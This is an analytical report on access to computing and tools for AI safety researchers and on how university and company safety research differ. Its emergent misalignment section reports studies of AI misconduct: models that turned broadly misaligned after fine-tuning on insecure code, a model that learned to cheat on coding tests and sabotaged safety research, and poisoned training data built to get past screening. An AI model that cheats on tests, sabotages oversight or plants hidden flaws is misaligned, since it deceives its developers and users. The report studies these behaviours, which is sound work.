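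These rules also explain why NDIF needed a special arrangement. A shared model has to be available all the time, but most supercomputers give each user a block of hours and then clear the machine. Heithoff's team ran into this problem when it tried to move its service to a university supercomputer. The US government's Argonne National Laboratory has built a service closer to NDIF's design, with about 35 models. According to Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*, only about ten are loaded at once, and requests for the others join a queue.

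The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that worked on HarmBench, runs a cluster for outside researchers who study AI safety. It began with 256 A100 processors, far fewer than a national supercomputer has, but its users don't share it with researchers in fields such as climate science or biology. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has more than 5,000 Nvidia processors and serves many fields.

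Companies also give away credits, as Thinking Machines does for Tinker. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that these credits can steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider's platform and make results harder to reproduce. This is plausible, but the article is a review and doesn't measure how often credits have these effects.

### Who gets the time

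Public programmes are open to researchers across the US, but those at large research universities use them most. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the top category for research activity, made up about 71% of users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. There are about 150 R1 universities, while ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions.

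These figures imply that the average R1 user received only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere. The main difference is in how many people at each kind of institution use the machines, which is partly expected because R1 universities employ many more researchers. It is impossible to say how much of the gap reflects unequal access without knowing how many people elsewhere wanted computing time. The data also end before the NAIRR pilot began, so they can't show whether it reached different people.

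Allen and Taufer identify the work of applying as one likely barrier. ACCESS approves small requests quickly, but large ones go through competitive review. A well-funded university has staff who help with proposals and engineers who know the machines, while a lecturer elsewhere with a heavy teaching load may have neither. Allen and Taufer both work at public universities outside the richest group and write partly from experience.

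Research money is also becoming more concentrated. Among 57 US computing departments that grant PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. NSF plans state and regional hubs to spread computing more widely. These hubs would address more of the problem if they provided engineers as well as processors.

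### Permission to study proprietary models

Outsiders can usually study a particular company's model only through its paid service, under the company's terms of use, so more processors don't help them. Marciniak points out that these terms can determine what research is allowed and when the company may suspend an account. He considers this kind of private power most worrying when a service is important, hard to replace and opaque, and users have no effective way to appeal.

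Testing refusals on a commercial model is especially awkward because running HarmBench means sending hundreds of requests for harmful material, which the company may take for abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic give some outside researchers free credits, but the companies choose who gets them, and the credits don't include access to a model's activations.

In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a "safe harbour" for good-faith testing. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules on reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. The main difficulty is telling careful researchers from criminals, since both may send the same prompts. The proposal partly addresses this by letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers in advance. That would help people at well-known institutions first, so the proposal would also need a route for independent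 researchers.

Legal protection would still leave outsiders with only the text a model produces, but NDIF's design suggests a way to offer more. Its developers at Bau Lab connect it to a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager for "structured access", in which a company lets approved researchers examine a model without handing over its parameters. A company could run an NNsight server on its own machines, accept experiments and return only permitted results.

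Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that this is technically feasible and encourage companies to do it. But a company might hesitate because activations could help competitors copy its model or attackers find weaknesses in it. NDIF's developers themselves warn that greater transparency can enable abuse. Limiting what leaves the server would reduce these risks but also rule out some experiments. Researchers would also have to trust that the company was running the same model it sells.

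Companies have so far been more willing to support research on open models. In January, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced Neuronpedia's collaborations with NDIF, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neuronpedia is a public website for exploring the insides of models. Gemma Scope 2, for example, helps researchers study Google's open-weight Gemma models, but not Gemini, the company's main commercial model.

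### Coding agents: less engineering, more computing

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, could supply some of the engineering skill that small groups lack. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, November 2026) models how an AI company should divide its processors between safety research, other research and customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, discloses that Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft under his direction, and that he checked all its output. He cites three related papers of his own from the same year.

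This shows that someone outside computer science can now produce technical work on AI safety without hiring a programmer. He might have been able to do so before, though, since many economists write simulations. His project also suited an agent, because the model is small enough to run in a web browser and he had the training to check the mathematics.

Training a language model is a harder case, but an agent could help with tasks such as finding the settings that cut Pythia-1B's training time from 41 days to 18. Khandelwal's team had at most 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques to try for each setup and could time each one in a few training steps. An agent can do this kind of search with little compute because speed is easy to measure.

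Many mistakes in RLHF are harder to spot, including the end-of-text and reward-score bugs described earlier. An agent may catch such an error, but a newcomer who can't read the code can't easily tell whether it has. In the German pilot, all the participants who gave feedback thought no-code tools could help non-technical people take part, but some had a similar worry, fearing that hiding the details would make results harder to understand and reproduce.

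Agents also create new problems. The best ones are commercial services, so a group has to pay for them or find credits, and a project that uses only open-weight models may again depend on a company's product. Agents also make it easy to start more experiments than a laboratory can run. Ten variants of the 92 GPU-hour job described earlier would occupy four GPUs for nearly ten days, however quickly an agent wrote the code. Agents therefore help most where a lack of programming skill is the main obstacle and each experiment needs little computing time. Interpretability work on NDIF is a good fit, since an experiment may need only a few lines of code and a fraction of a second on a model that is already loaded.

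## Emergent misalignment: a finding made outside the frontier labs

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues, most of whom worked outside frontier labs, reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Another alignment researcher recalls in a blog post, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the finding "caused quite a stir" when *Nature* published it in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built on it, so examining the inputs it required is a good way to test how much free tools contribute to influential work.

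### Insecure code and its controls

The training data were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Owain Evans, who worked on the study and directs the non-profit Truthful AI, described the control experiments in an interview with 80,000 Hours. When the team removed the flaws from the code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the flaws stayed but the users asked for them, for instance as examples for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to depend not just on the flaws, but on the assistant giving the code to someone who didn't ask for them and may not notice them.

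The team also checked whether the training had simply removed the model's safeguards. In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans says that the model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a jailbroken one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and found the same. Its insecure-code version of GPT-4o refused 98.1% of requests on StrongREJECT, and a version trained on secure code refused 99.0%, so a laboratory that relied on that benchmark would have missed the problem.

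The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley's team reported 20% for GPT-4o on eight questions, but they picked those questions afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein used the same eight questions and found misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code version. The effect is real, but the 20% figure overstates how often it occurs. The insecure-code model scored 32 points below the secure-code one on a 100-point alignment scale when asked for its wish, but less than 3 points below when told that the user was bored.

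### Why one processor was enough

Evans says the original experiment produced much less misalignment in the open-weight Qwen and Llama models his team tried than in GPT-4o. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, among the open models, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialized for programming.

Turner and colleagues then looked for the simplest setting that would produce the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that they studied models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and that a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. That misalignment rate is twice the highest for GPT-4o, graded the same way. The choice of data matters. Evans says that insecure code affects weaker models unreliably, but that other narrow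 kinds of bad behaviour do affect them.

These experiments need little hardware because they use LoRA, the technique behind Tinker, which leaves the original model frozen. For a matrix of parameters $W$, LoRA trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product, usually multiplied by a fixed scaling factor:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. $B$ has 5,000 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 5,000 columns. Betley's team set $r$ to 32, which gives 320,000 trainable numbers for such a matrix, or 1.3% of the original. Turner's team went as low as $r = 1$ on a single matrix in the whole model.

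Full training of a 14-billion-parameter model takes 196 gigabytes of memory, at 14 bytes per parameter. With LoRA, the frozen model takes 28 gigabytes and the trainable part about 2.5, which leaves room on one 80-gigabyte processor for the other calculations. Full training of a 0.5-billion-parameter model needs only about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card.

The training is also short, because the model learns from answers already in the data and doesn't have to generate any. Suppose 5,400 examples average 500 tokens each, for a total of 2.7 million tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 14-billion-parameter model needs about $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would finish in about ten minutes. Even if real code were several times slower, the run would cost a few dollars, while generation alone for the small reinforcement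 learning job described earlier took 92 GPU-hours.

This arithmetic shows that a group with one processor could take part, but not how many did. Schreiber and Goldstein's review covers about a dozen follow-up studies from roughly a year. At least four of them tested only models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, which fits the idea that small models let more people take part. But some of those researchers may have had large clusters and chosen small models for convenience.

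### Do small-model results hold for larger ones?

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on both secure and insecure code. They used two random seeds for nearly every model. An AI judge then scored each model's answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. These are some of the gaps between the secure and insecure versions, where a positive number means that insecure code made the model worse:

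| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only the two models at the top showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that insecure code reliably causes misalignment only above about 200 billion parameters. That threshold is fragile. Llama-3.1-70B did not meet the standard because its first run had a p-value of 0.051, just above the limit of 0.05. The correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment is based on 13 models, one of which is GPT-4o, whose size outsiders can only estimate.

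Evans suggests that size might matter because weaker models may miss a step in learning that the assistant is malicious. A model has to detect the flaw, recognize that the user didn't ask for it, and infer that the user may be fooled. This could also explain why a 32-billion-parameter coding model showed a stronger effect than other open models, since it should be better at detecting flaws.

Bad medical advice is easier to recognize, and training on it made all 12 models misaligned, including the smallest. But the misalignment test includes questions about human safety, so a model may score badly just for giving the kind of reckless advice it was trained to give. On TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness and is less closely related to the training data, only seven of the 12 got worse, and the effect again grew with model size.

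Results from small models therefore predicted that larger ones would be vulnerable, but not how vulnerable. A small model that stays well behaved after training on insecure code is weak evidence that a large one will. Larger models are also harder to test thoroughly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five random seeds for each setup with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one with 70-billion-parameter models, because of limited computing power. With only one seed, Schreiber and Goldstein could have reported either that Llama-3.1-70B was affected or that it wasn't.

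Convenience also influences which models researchers choose. The benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) covers eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, none above 70 billion parameters. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, because LoRA works differently on them. As a result, it tests Meta and Mistral models that are less capable than the companies' flagships. It also excludes DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two open models that insecure code affected most consistently.

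### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Wang and colleagues, all at OpenAI, published their study four months after the original paper. They reproduced the effect with insecure code and found it again with incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers.

They then looked for a cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the most promising ones from those of the misaligned models to see whether that removed the misalignment.

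The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that strengthening a malicious one makes insecure code more likely but also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour.

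Other work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if training includes an extra penalty, similar to the drift penalty in RLHF, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applied a similar analysis to several models. In all of them, features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks became more active, and features for refusal became less active. But most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment, so the toxic persona is probably only part of the explanation.

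OpenAI's team also found that fewer than 200 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. Evans is more cautious about such repairs. His group found that a repaired model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original bad data.

At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect could arise by accident. As Evans describes it, they put a Claude model through training similar to the company's own, including some coding tasks it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, became more broadly misaligned, and tried to sabotage safety research when they used it on a real codebase. OpenAI's results with cheating were milder. Its models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although they became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

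Both companies also found unintended misalignment in "helpful-only" models, which they train to answer every request and use internally. OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Outsiders could not have discovered this because they have no access to these models.

Company researchers have more recently tested whether developers can catch bad training data by screening it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude try to write data that would pass a screen like Anthropic's own and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that bad data with little effect alone can create a hidden weakness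 when mixed with clean, contrasting data. In one experiment, the misalignment rate was 7% after training on the bad data alone, about the same as before training, and 16% after training on the mixture. The higher rate appeared only with a particular kind of prompt. Checking each dataset separately could miss this effect, though Clarke's team has shown it only in small models and with data built for the purpose.

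Clarke's study also shows how closely outside researchers now work with Anthropic. It came from the company's fellowship programme in collaboration with Truthful AI, and its authors include Evans and researchers from universities in Warsaw and Freiburg. James Chua worked on it while at Truthful AI and is now at Anthropic.

### Which inputs were essential

An experiment like Betley's needs several inputs, and some are much easier to replace than others:

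| Input | Supplier | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | An earlier study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which Betley's team adapted | New requests written by a language model |
| Fine-tuning of GPT-4o, including the processors | OpenAI's paid service | None |
| Open weights | Alibaba for Qwen, Meta for Llama | Another open-weight family |
| Training code for open models | Free libraries such as TRL | A short program written for the purpose |
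| Processors for open models | A university, a computing grant or a rental company | Any of the other two |
| Grading of thousands of answers | A commercial language model | An open-weight judge, or people at much higher cost |

The GPT-4o result needed no alignment toolkit, because OpenAI sells a service that takes a customer's file of examples and returns a fine-tuned model. The result did depend on OpenAI's permission, since the company could have rejected the data or closed the service. OpenAI now has a reason to be stricter, because Wang and colleagues list fine-tuning services as a way for attackers to make a model misaligned.

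Depending on OpenAI's service also limited what researchers could learn. With open models, Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy every five steps and found that misalignment usually appeared late. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment, so stopping early would have avoided most of the harm. OpenAI's service returns only the finished model, so for GPT-4o they could only lower the learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

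Stopping training early only partly solves the problem. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B still gave misaligned answers to hostile prompts 43% to 48% of the time, almost as often as the fully trained version. The pair could discover this because they controlled the training. But a 671-billion-parameter model takes up about 1,340 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for any one of Delta's largest machines, so work on that scale again requires a cluster or a paid service.

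Free libraries saved time in the open-weight experiments but were not essential. Fine-tuning on fixed examples requires no reward model or rollouts, so a competent programmer could write the code in a few days. But without open weights, neither Turner's small models nor outside research on the effect's internal causes would have been possible. Toolkits probably made follow-up studies more numerous and faster, especially for people with little engineering experience, but they don't explain the original discovery.

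The scarcest input may have been the idea of asking a model trained on code about other subjects. Evans knows of no theory that predicted the effect. His team also asked people in a small survey to guess the outcome, and the respondents did not expect it.

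## Who publishes safety research, and how university and company priorities differ

The cases so far come from groups that released well-known tools or results, so they don't show who does most of the safety research. Several teams have counted papers to find out. In the best-known comparison, leading American universities published more safety papers than leading companies, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' research, and company papers received far more citations.

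### Six universities and five companies

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington) with papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all dated from January 2020 to March 2025. Many papers had authors at several institutions, so the team split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper.

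On this measure, the universities published 438 papers on safety and reliability, about 12% of their 3,578 papers on generative AI. The companies published 255, about 17% of their 1,527. An appendix lists smaller totals, 3,140 and 1,272, which exclude the safety papers, so dividing by them overstates the shares as 14% and 20%.

To find the safety papers, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "alignment" and "evaluation", which removed about half of the papers. An OpenAI model then removed about two-thirds of the rest and sorted the remaining papers into eight categories. Each paper could have only one category, so a study of bias in a reward model had to count as either ethics or alignment.

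The academic and corporate samples are both narrow. Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google, wrote 63% of the company papers. The universities are all prominent American ones, so the count leaves out Peking University, where OmniSafe and Safe RLHF began, and Northeastern, which leads NDIF. A paper written entirely at a non-profit such as Redwood Research counts as neither academic nor corporate.

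### What each side studies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an earlier count that covered only companies, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. Only two concerned systems that are safe by design, for example because a formal proof rules out certain behaviour. One dealt with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise faulty to study the fault. None dealt with AI control or with risks from AI systems interacting.

 

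Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and warned that these areas might progress slowly without outside funding. The forecast soon looked too pessimistic about model organisms, as OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately produced misaligned models in 2025 to study emergent misalignment.

In the larger sample, Strauss and colleagues also found that company research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. But their alignment category covers making models helpful as well as preventing deception, so ordinary product improvement can count as safety research. It also includes several company papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user, which could have been classified as a risk of deployed products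 instead.

The team then searched all the generative AI papers for topics that matter once a product is in use. These are five of the eight topics, with shares calculated from the totals above:

| Topic | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
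| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |

Strauss's team concludes that companies severely neglect such risks, which appear in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The gap is real but small, and both figures are low. Companies devoted about twice the share of their papers to errors, which paying customers notice. The search also matched papers by topic, and only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers it found counted as safety research.

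Paper counts provide less evidence about whether universities favour formal guarantees and small models, but the earlier cases are consistent with both preferences. For example, university researchers led the work on statistical guarantees for Safe RLHF and tested it on models with a few billion parameters.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of how companies oversee capable agents. Strauss's team found hardly any company papers on agents up to March 2025, but it excluded system cards, where companies describe many of their tests and safeguards. A company that monitors its own agents may publish the results in a system card or not publish them at all.

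### Safety papers at the main conferences

A more recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), used open-weight models from DeepSeek to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025.

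Three topics made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers: interpretability with 761, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 422, and alignment training with 398. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for only 28. Silva and Oduro take this as a sign that the field rarely studies the catastrophes it warns about.

The count can understate research on control and scheming, because each paper was assigned only one main topic and researchers also publish a lot of this work outside conferences. It includes 113 papers on scalable oversight, which is about supervising systems that people can't easily check, and much interpretability research has the same long-term purpose. The count doesn't separate universities from companies, so it can't show which of them neglects these topics.

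### Two communities, two meanings of alignment

Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, though both say they want AI to reflect human values. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper by the share of its keywords that came from a safety list or an ethics list, and each author by their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The figure would have been about half if researchers had chosen collaborators without regard to field.

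The 83.1% figure needs careful interpretation because 51% of these authors had used keywords from both lists. The published rates for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if the calculation used two groups, so it must have excluded the mixed authors or assigned each to one group. Either way, the figure doesn't reflect the many authors whose work touches both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the fields is fragile, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so dependence on a few prolific people seems to be mostly a feature of co-authorship in general.

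AI ethics and safety researchers also appear to rarely engage with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 papers on how far they discussed the other field and combined its ideas with their own. It placed 95.4% in the lowest group, "disengagement". Many of those papers, such as a technical paper on noisy data, had no reason to discuss the other field. More tellingly, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

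In Roytburg and Miller's account, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. If a chatbot were trained on the Peking group's harm labels, a safety researcher might ask whether it follows those labels under attack, while an ethics researcher might ask who wrote them and which users they serve badly.

Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a training process. The two fields can still work together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that they do so most often on the question of whose values a model should learn. About 31% of the papers that seriously combined the two fields dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers.

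The division can hide safety problems. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. Although these harms are side effects of safety measures, the papers presented them as ethics research. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Silva and Oduro argue that a field that claims to protect humanity can't leave others to deal with such harms.

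The boundary between alignment and ethics also affects who appears to do alignment research. Counting ethics papers as alignment would nearly double the conference total for 2025 and make universities look more important, since they do most of the work on bias.

### China's share, and routes outside universities

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of safety and counts articles with English titles and abstracts. Its figures for 2019 to 2024 include these countries:

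| Country | Share of safety articles | Growth | Share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |

Tsinghua University ranked second with 588 articles, behind Carnegie Mellon with 646. But China's share of safety research is lower than its position in AI as a whole would suggest, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks it first in the world for AI publications and citations. The gap used to be wider by one measure. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021. The observatory's data excludes articles published only in Chinese, so its figures probably understate China's work.

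The Emerging Technology Observatory's article counts can't be safely compared between editions. *Still a drop in the bucket* credited the United States with 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500. The newer edition credits it with 11,829 from 2019 to 2024. American output can't have fallen that much while the field was growing, so the method or the data must have changed.

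Chinese researchers also work on the risks of advanced systems. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety, many from 11 groups. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a wave of newer papers on agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguise misaligned actions as legitimate.

Partnerships with companies are common at Chinese universities. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) reports that 1,919 of 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences from 2010 to 2023 were joint work between academia and industry. Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers were Chinese. verl's mixed academic and company origins fit this pattern.

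People also enter safety research without a university post. Silva did most of the work on the conference count during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and her co-author works at a non-profit institute. They rented access to open-weight models instead of running models themselves. Clarke's study of poisoned data came out of Anthropic's fellowship, and Truthful AI, a non-profit, helped discover emergent misalignment.

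Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they also collected papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Counts limited to conferences or universities will understate what fellows and non-profits contribute, and none of the counts described here gives their share of the total.

### Incentives, access and beliefs

Companies have commercial reasons to prefer some safety topics. Delaney and colleagues list three: protecting their reputation, complying with regulation and making products more useful. RLHF makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful, which helps explain why work on human feedback came first in their count. Strauss's team adds that companies have a reason not to publish some findings, because records of bias or manipulation could help someone sue them.

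Academics have incentives too, because their careers depend on publishing. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities because it produces papers and doesn't require the largest models. Pressure to publish may also explain why 94% of the conference safety papers used automated measurements and only about 1% studied people. A benchmark gives results in hours, while a study of people requires recruitment, payment and usually ethical approval.

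Unequal access is a second explanation. Companies hold their users' conversations, incident reports and fine-tuning data, and they have recently disclosed less about their models. According to Stanford HAI, developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Outsiders would need to see how a company monitors its own agents to study how well that monitoring works.

Access influences researchers' methods more than their choice of topics. Universities publish relatively more than companies on medicine and misinformation, even though both topics involve the harms of deployed products. Researchers without usage records can still put invented medical questions to a public model. In the conference count, only 5% of ethics papers and 1% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems.

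The third explanation is that people disagree about which risks matter most. Strauss's team traces company interest in alignment partly to a philosophy that emphasizes unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. Such beliefs help explain the split between safety and ethics, but they explain the split between companies and universities less well. For example, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where StrongREJECT began, is a university group that has long been interested in catastrophic risk.

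Incentives seem to best explain the companies' focus on feedback and errors, while access seems to best explain their near-monopoly on internal monitoring. Beliefs are hard to separate from either, because someone may join a frontier lab out of worry about very capable AI. Following researchers who change employers would help separate them. The employer's incentives or access probably matter if researchers change topics after the move, whereas beliefs probably came first if they were already working on the same topics.

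### Who influences whom

Company papers in Strauss's sample averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. The company average should be higher still, because the data omit the InstructGPT paper's roughly 13,000 citations. Citations partly reflect fame, but companies have also influenced university research more directly. University groups built toolkits around OpenAI's training recipe, used its models as judges, and based HarmBench's categories on company policies.

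*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examines about 9,000 AI papers with public code. Papers by academics alone covered a wider range of topics than papers with a company author. Teams that mixed academics and company researchers chose topics much like those of company teams. Company partners may steer academics, or companies may seek out academics who already share their interests, and the data don't show which.

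He also found that academic and company teams maintained their code about equally well, and that academics answered reported problems slightly faster. That is better than the history of abandoned research software might suggest, although these were mostly smaller projects than verl.

Ideas also move from universities to companies. DPO came from Stanford, and OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted StrongREJECT. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities can't compete at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality and reproducibility of research. Shared tests are a good example of that role. But a team mostly from outside the companies found emergent misalignment, which the companies had missed, so universities have reason not to give up on discovery.

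Tools, as well as people, can influence research. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for one form of this influence, in which an idea can succeed because it suits the available machines and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. The many variants of DPO and the follow-ups to Safe RLHF fit this argument.

The conference count also fits this explanation, since interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training all have good free software. But popular topics also attract toolmakers. To test whether a tool helped its topic grow, researchers could check whether the topic grew faster than similar topics after the tool appeared, and whether it was already growing faster before.

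### What a test of toolkits would need

The number of safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Most of the language-model toolkits described here appeared shortly before or during this rise. So did ChatGPT and capable open-weight models, either of which could have drawn people into the field without any toolkit. The observatory's broader count had already grown by 312% between 2018 and 2023, so a lot of the growth came before the toolkits could have had much effect.

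A causal test would first need to measure participation directly, for example by counting the people or universities that publish their first safety paper. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data, 78% appeared on only one paper. Many of them may be newcomers, but the network analysis excluded them.

The test would also need a comparison group, which is difficult because anyone can download free code on the day of its release. One solution is to encourage some people to use it. Suppose organizers randomly choose half of a group of interested researchers and offer them help with a toolkit. A year later, 60% of the chosen half and 30% of the others have used it, and 18% and 15% have published a first safety paper. The offer raised use by 30 points and publication by 3. If it worked only through the toolkit, then about one in ten of the extra users published because of it:

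$$\frac{18\% - 15\%}{60\% - 30\%} = 10\%$$

The comparison group must be free to use other software, since the question is whether this toolkit adds anything to what people could already find. The help should also be limited to the toolkit, because a course with expert mentors might produce papers even without it.

Sample size is the main obstacle. The organizers would need about 2,400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 18%, or about 250 in each half for a difference between 15% and 25%. The German copy of NDIF had 29 applicants.

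Researchers could run cheaper but weaker tests using existing eligibility rules. NDIF gives free computing only to people with an American affiliation or collaborator, so researchers could compare how interpretability research grew inside and outside the United States after NDIF opened. But the US national programme of free computing began in the same period, so the comparison would not separate the effects of the two programmes.

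No published study appears to have tested the causal effect of giving people access to a tool. Houssard comes closest by comparing teams and their code, but he doesn't measure that effect. Programmes that already turn away qualified applicants could begin to fill the gap by selecting from the qualified applicants at random and recording what those accepted and those rejected publish.
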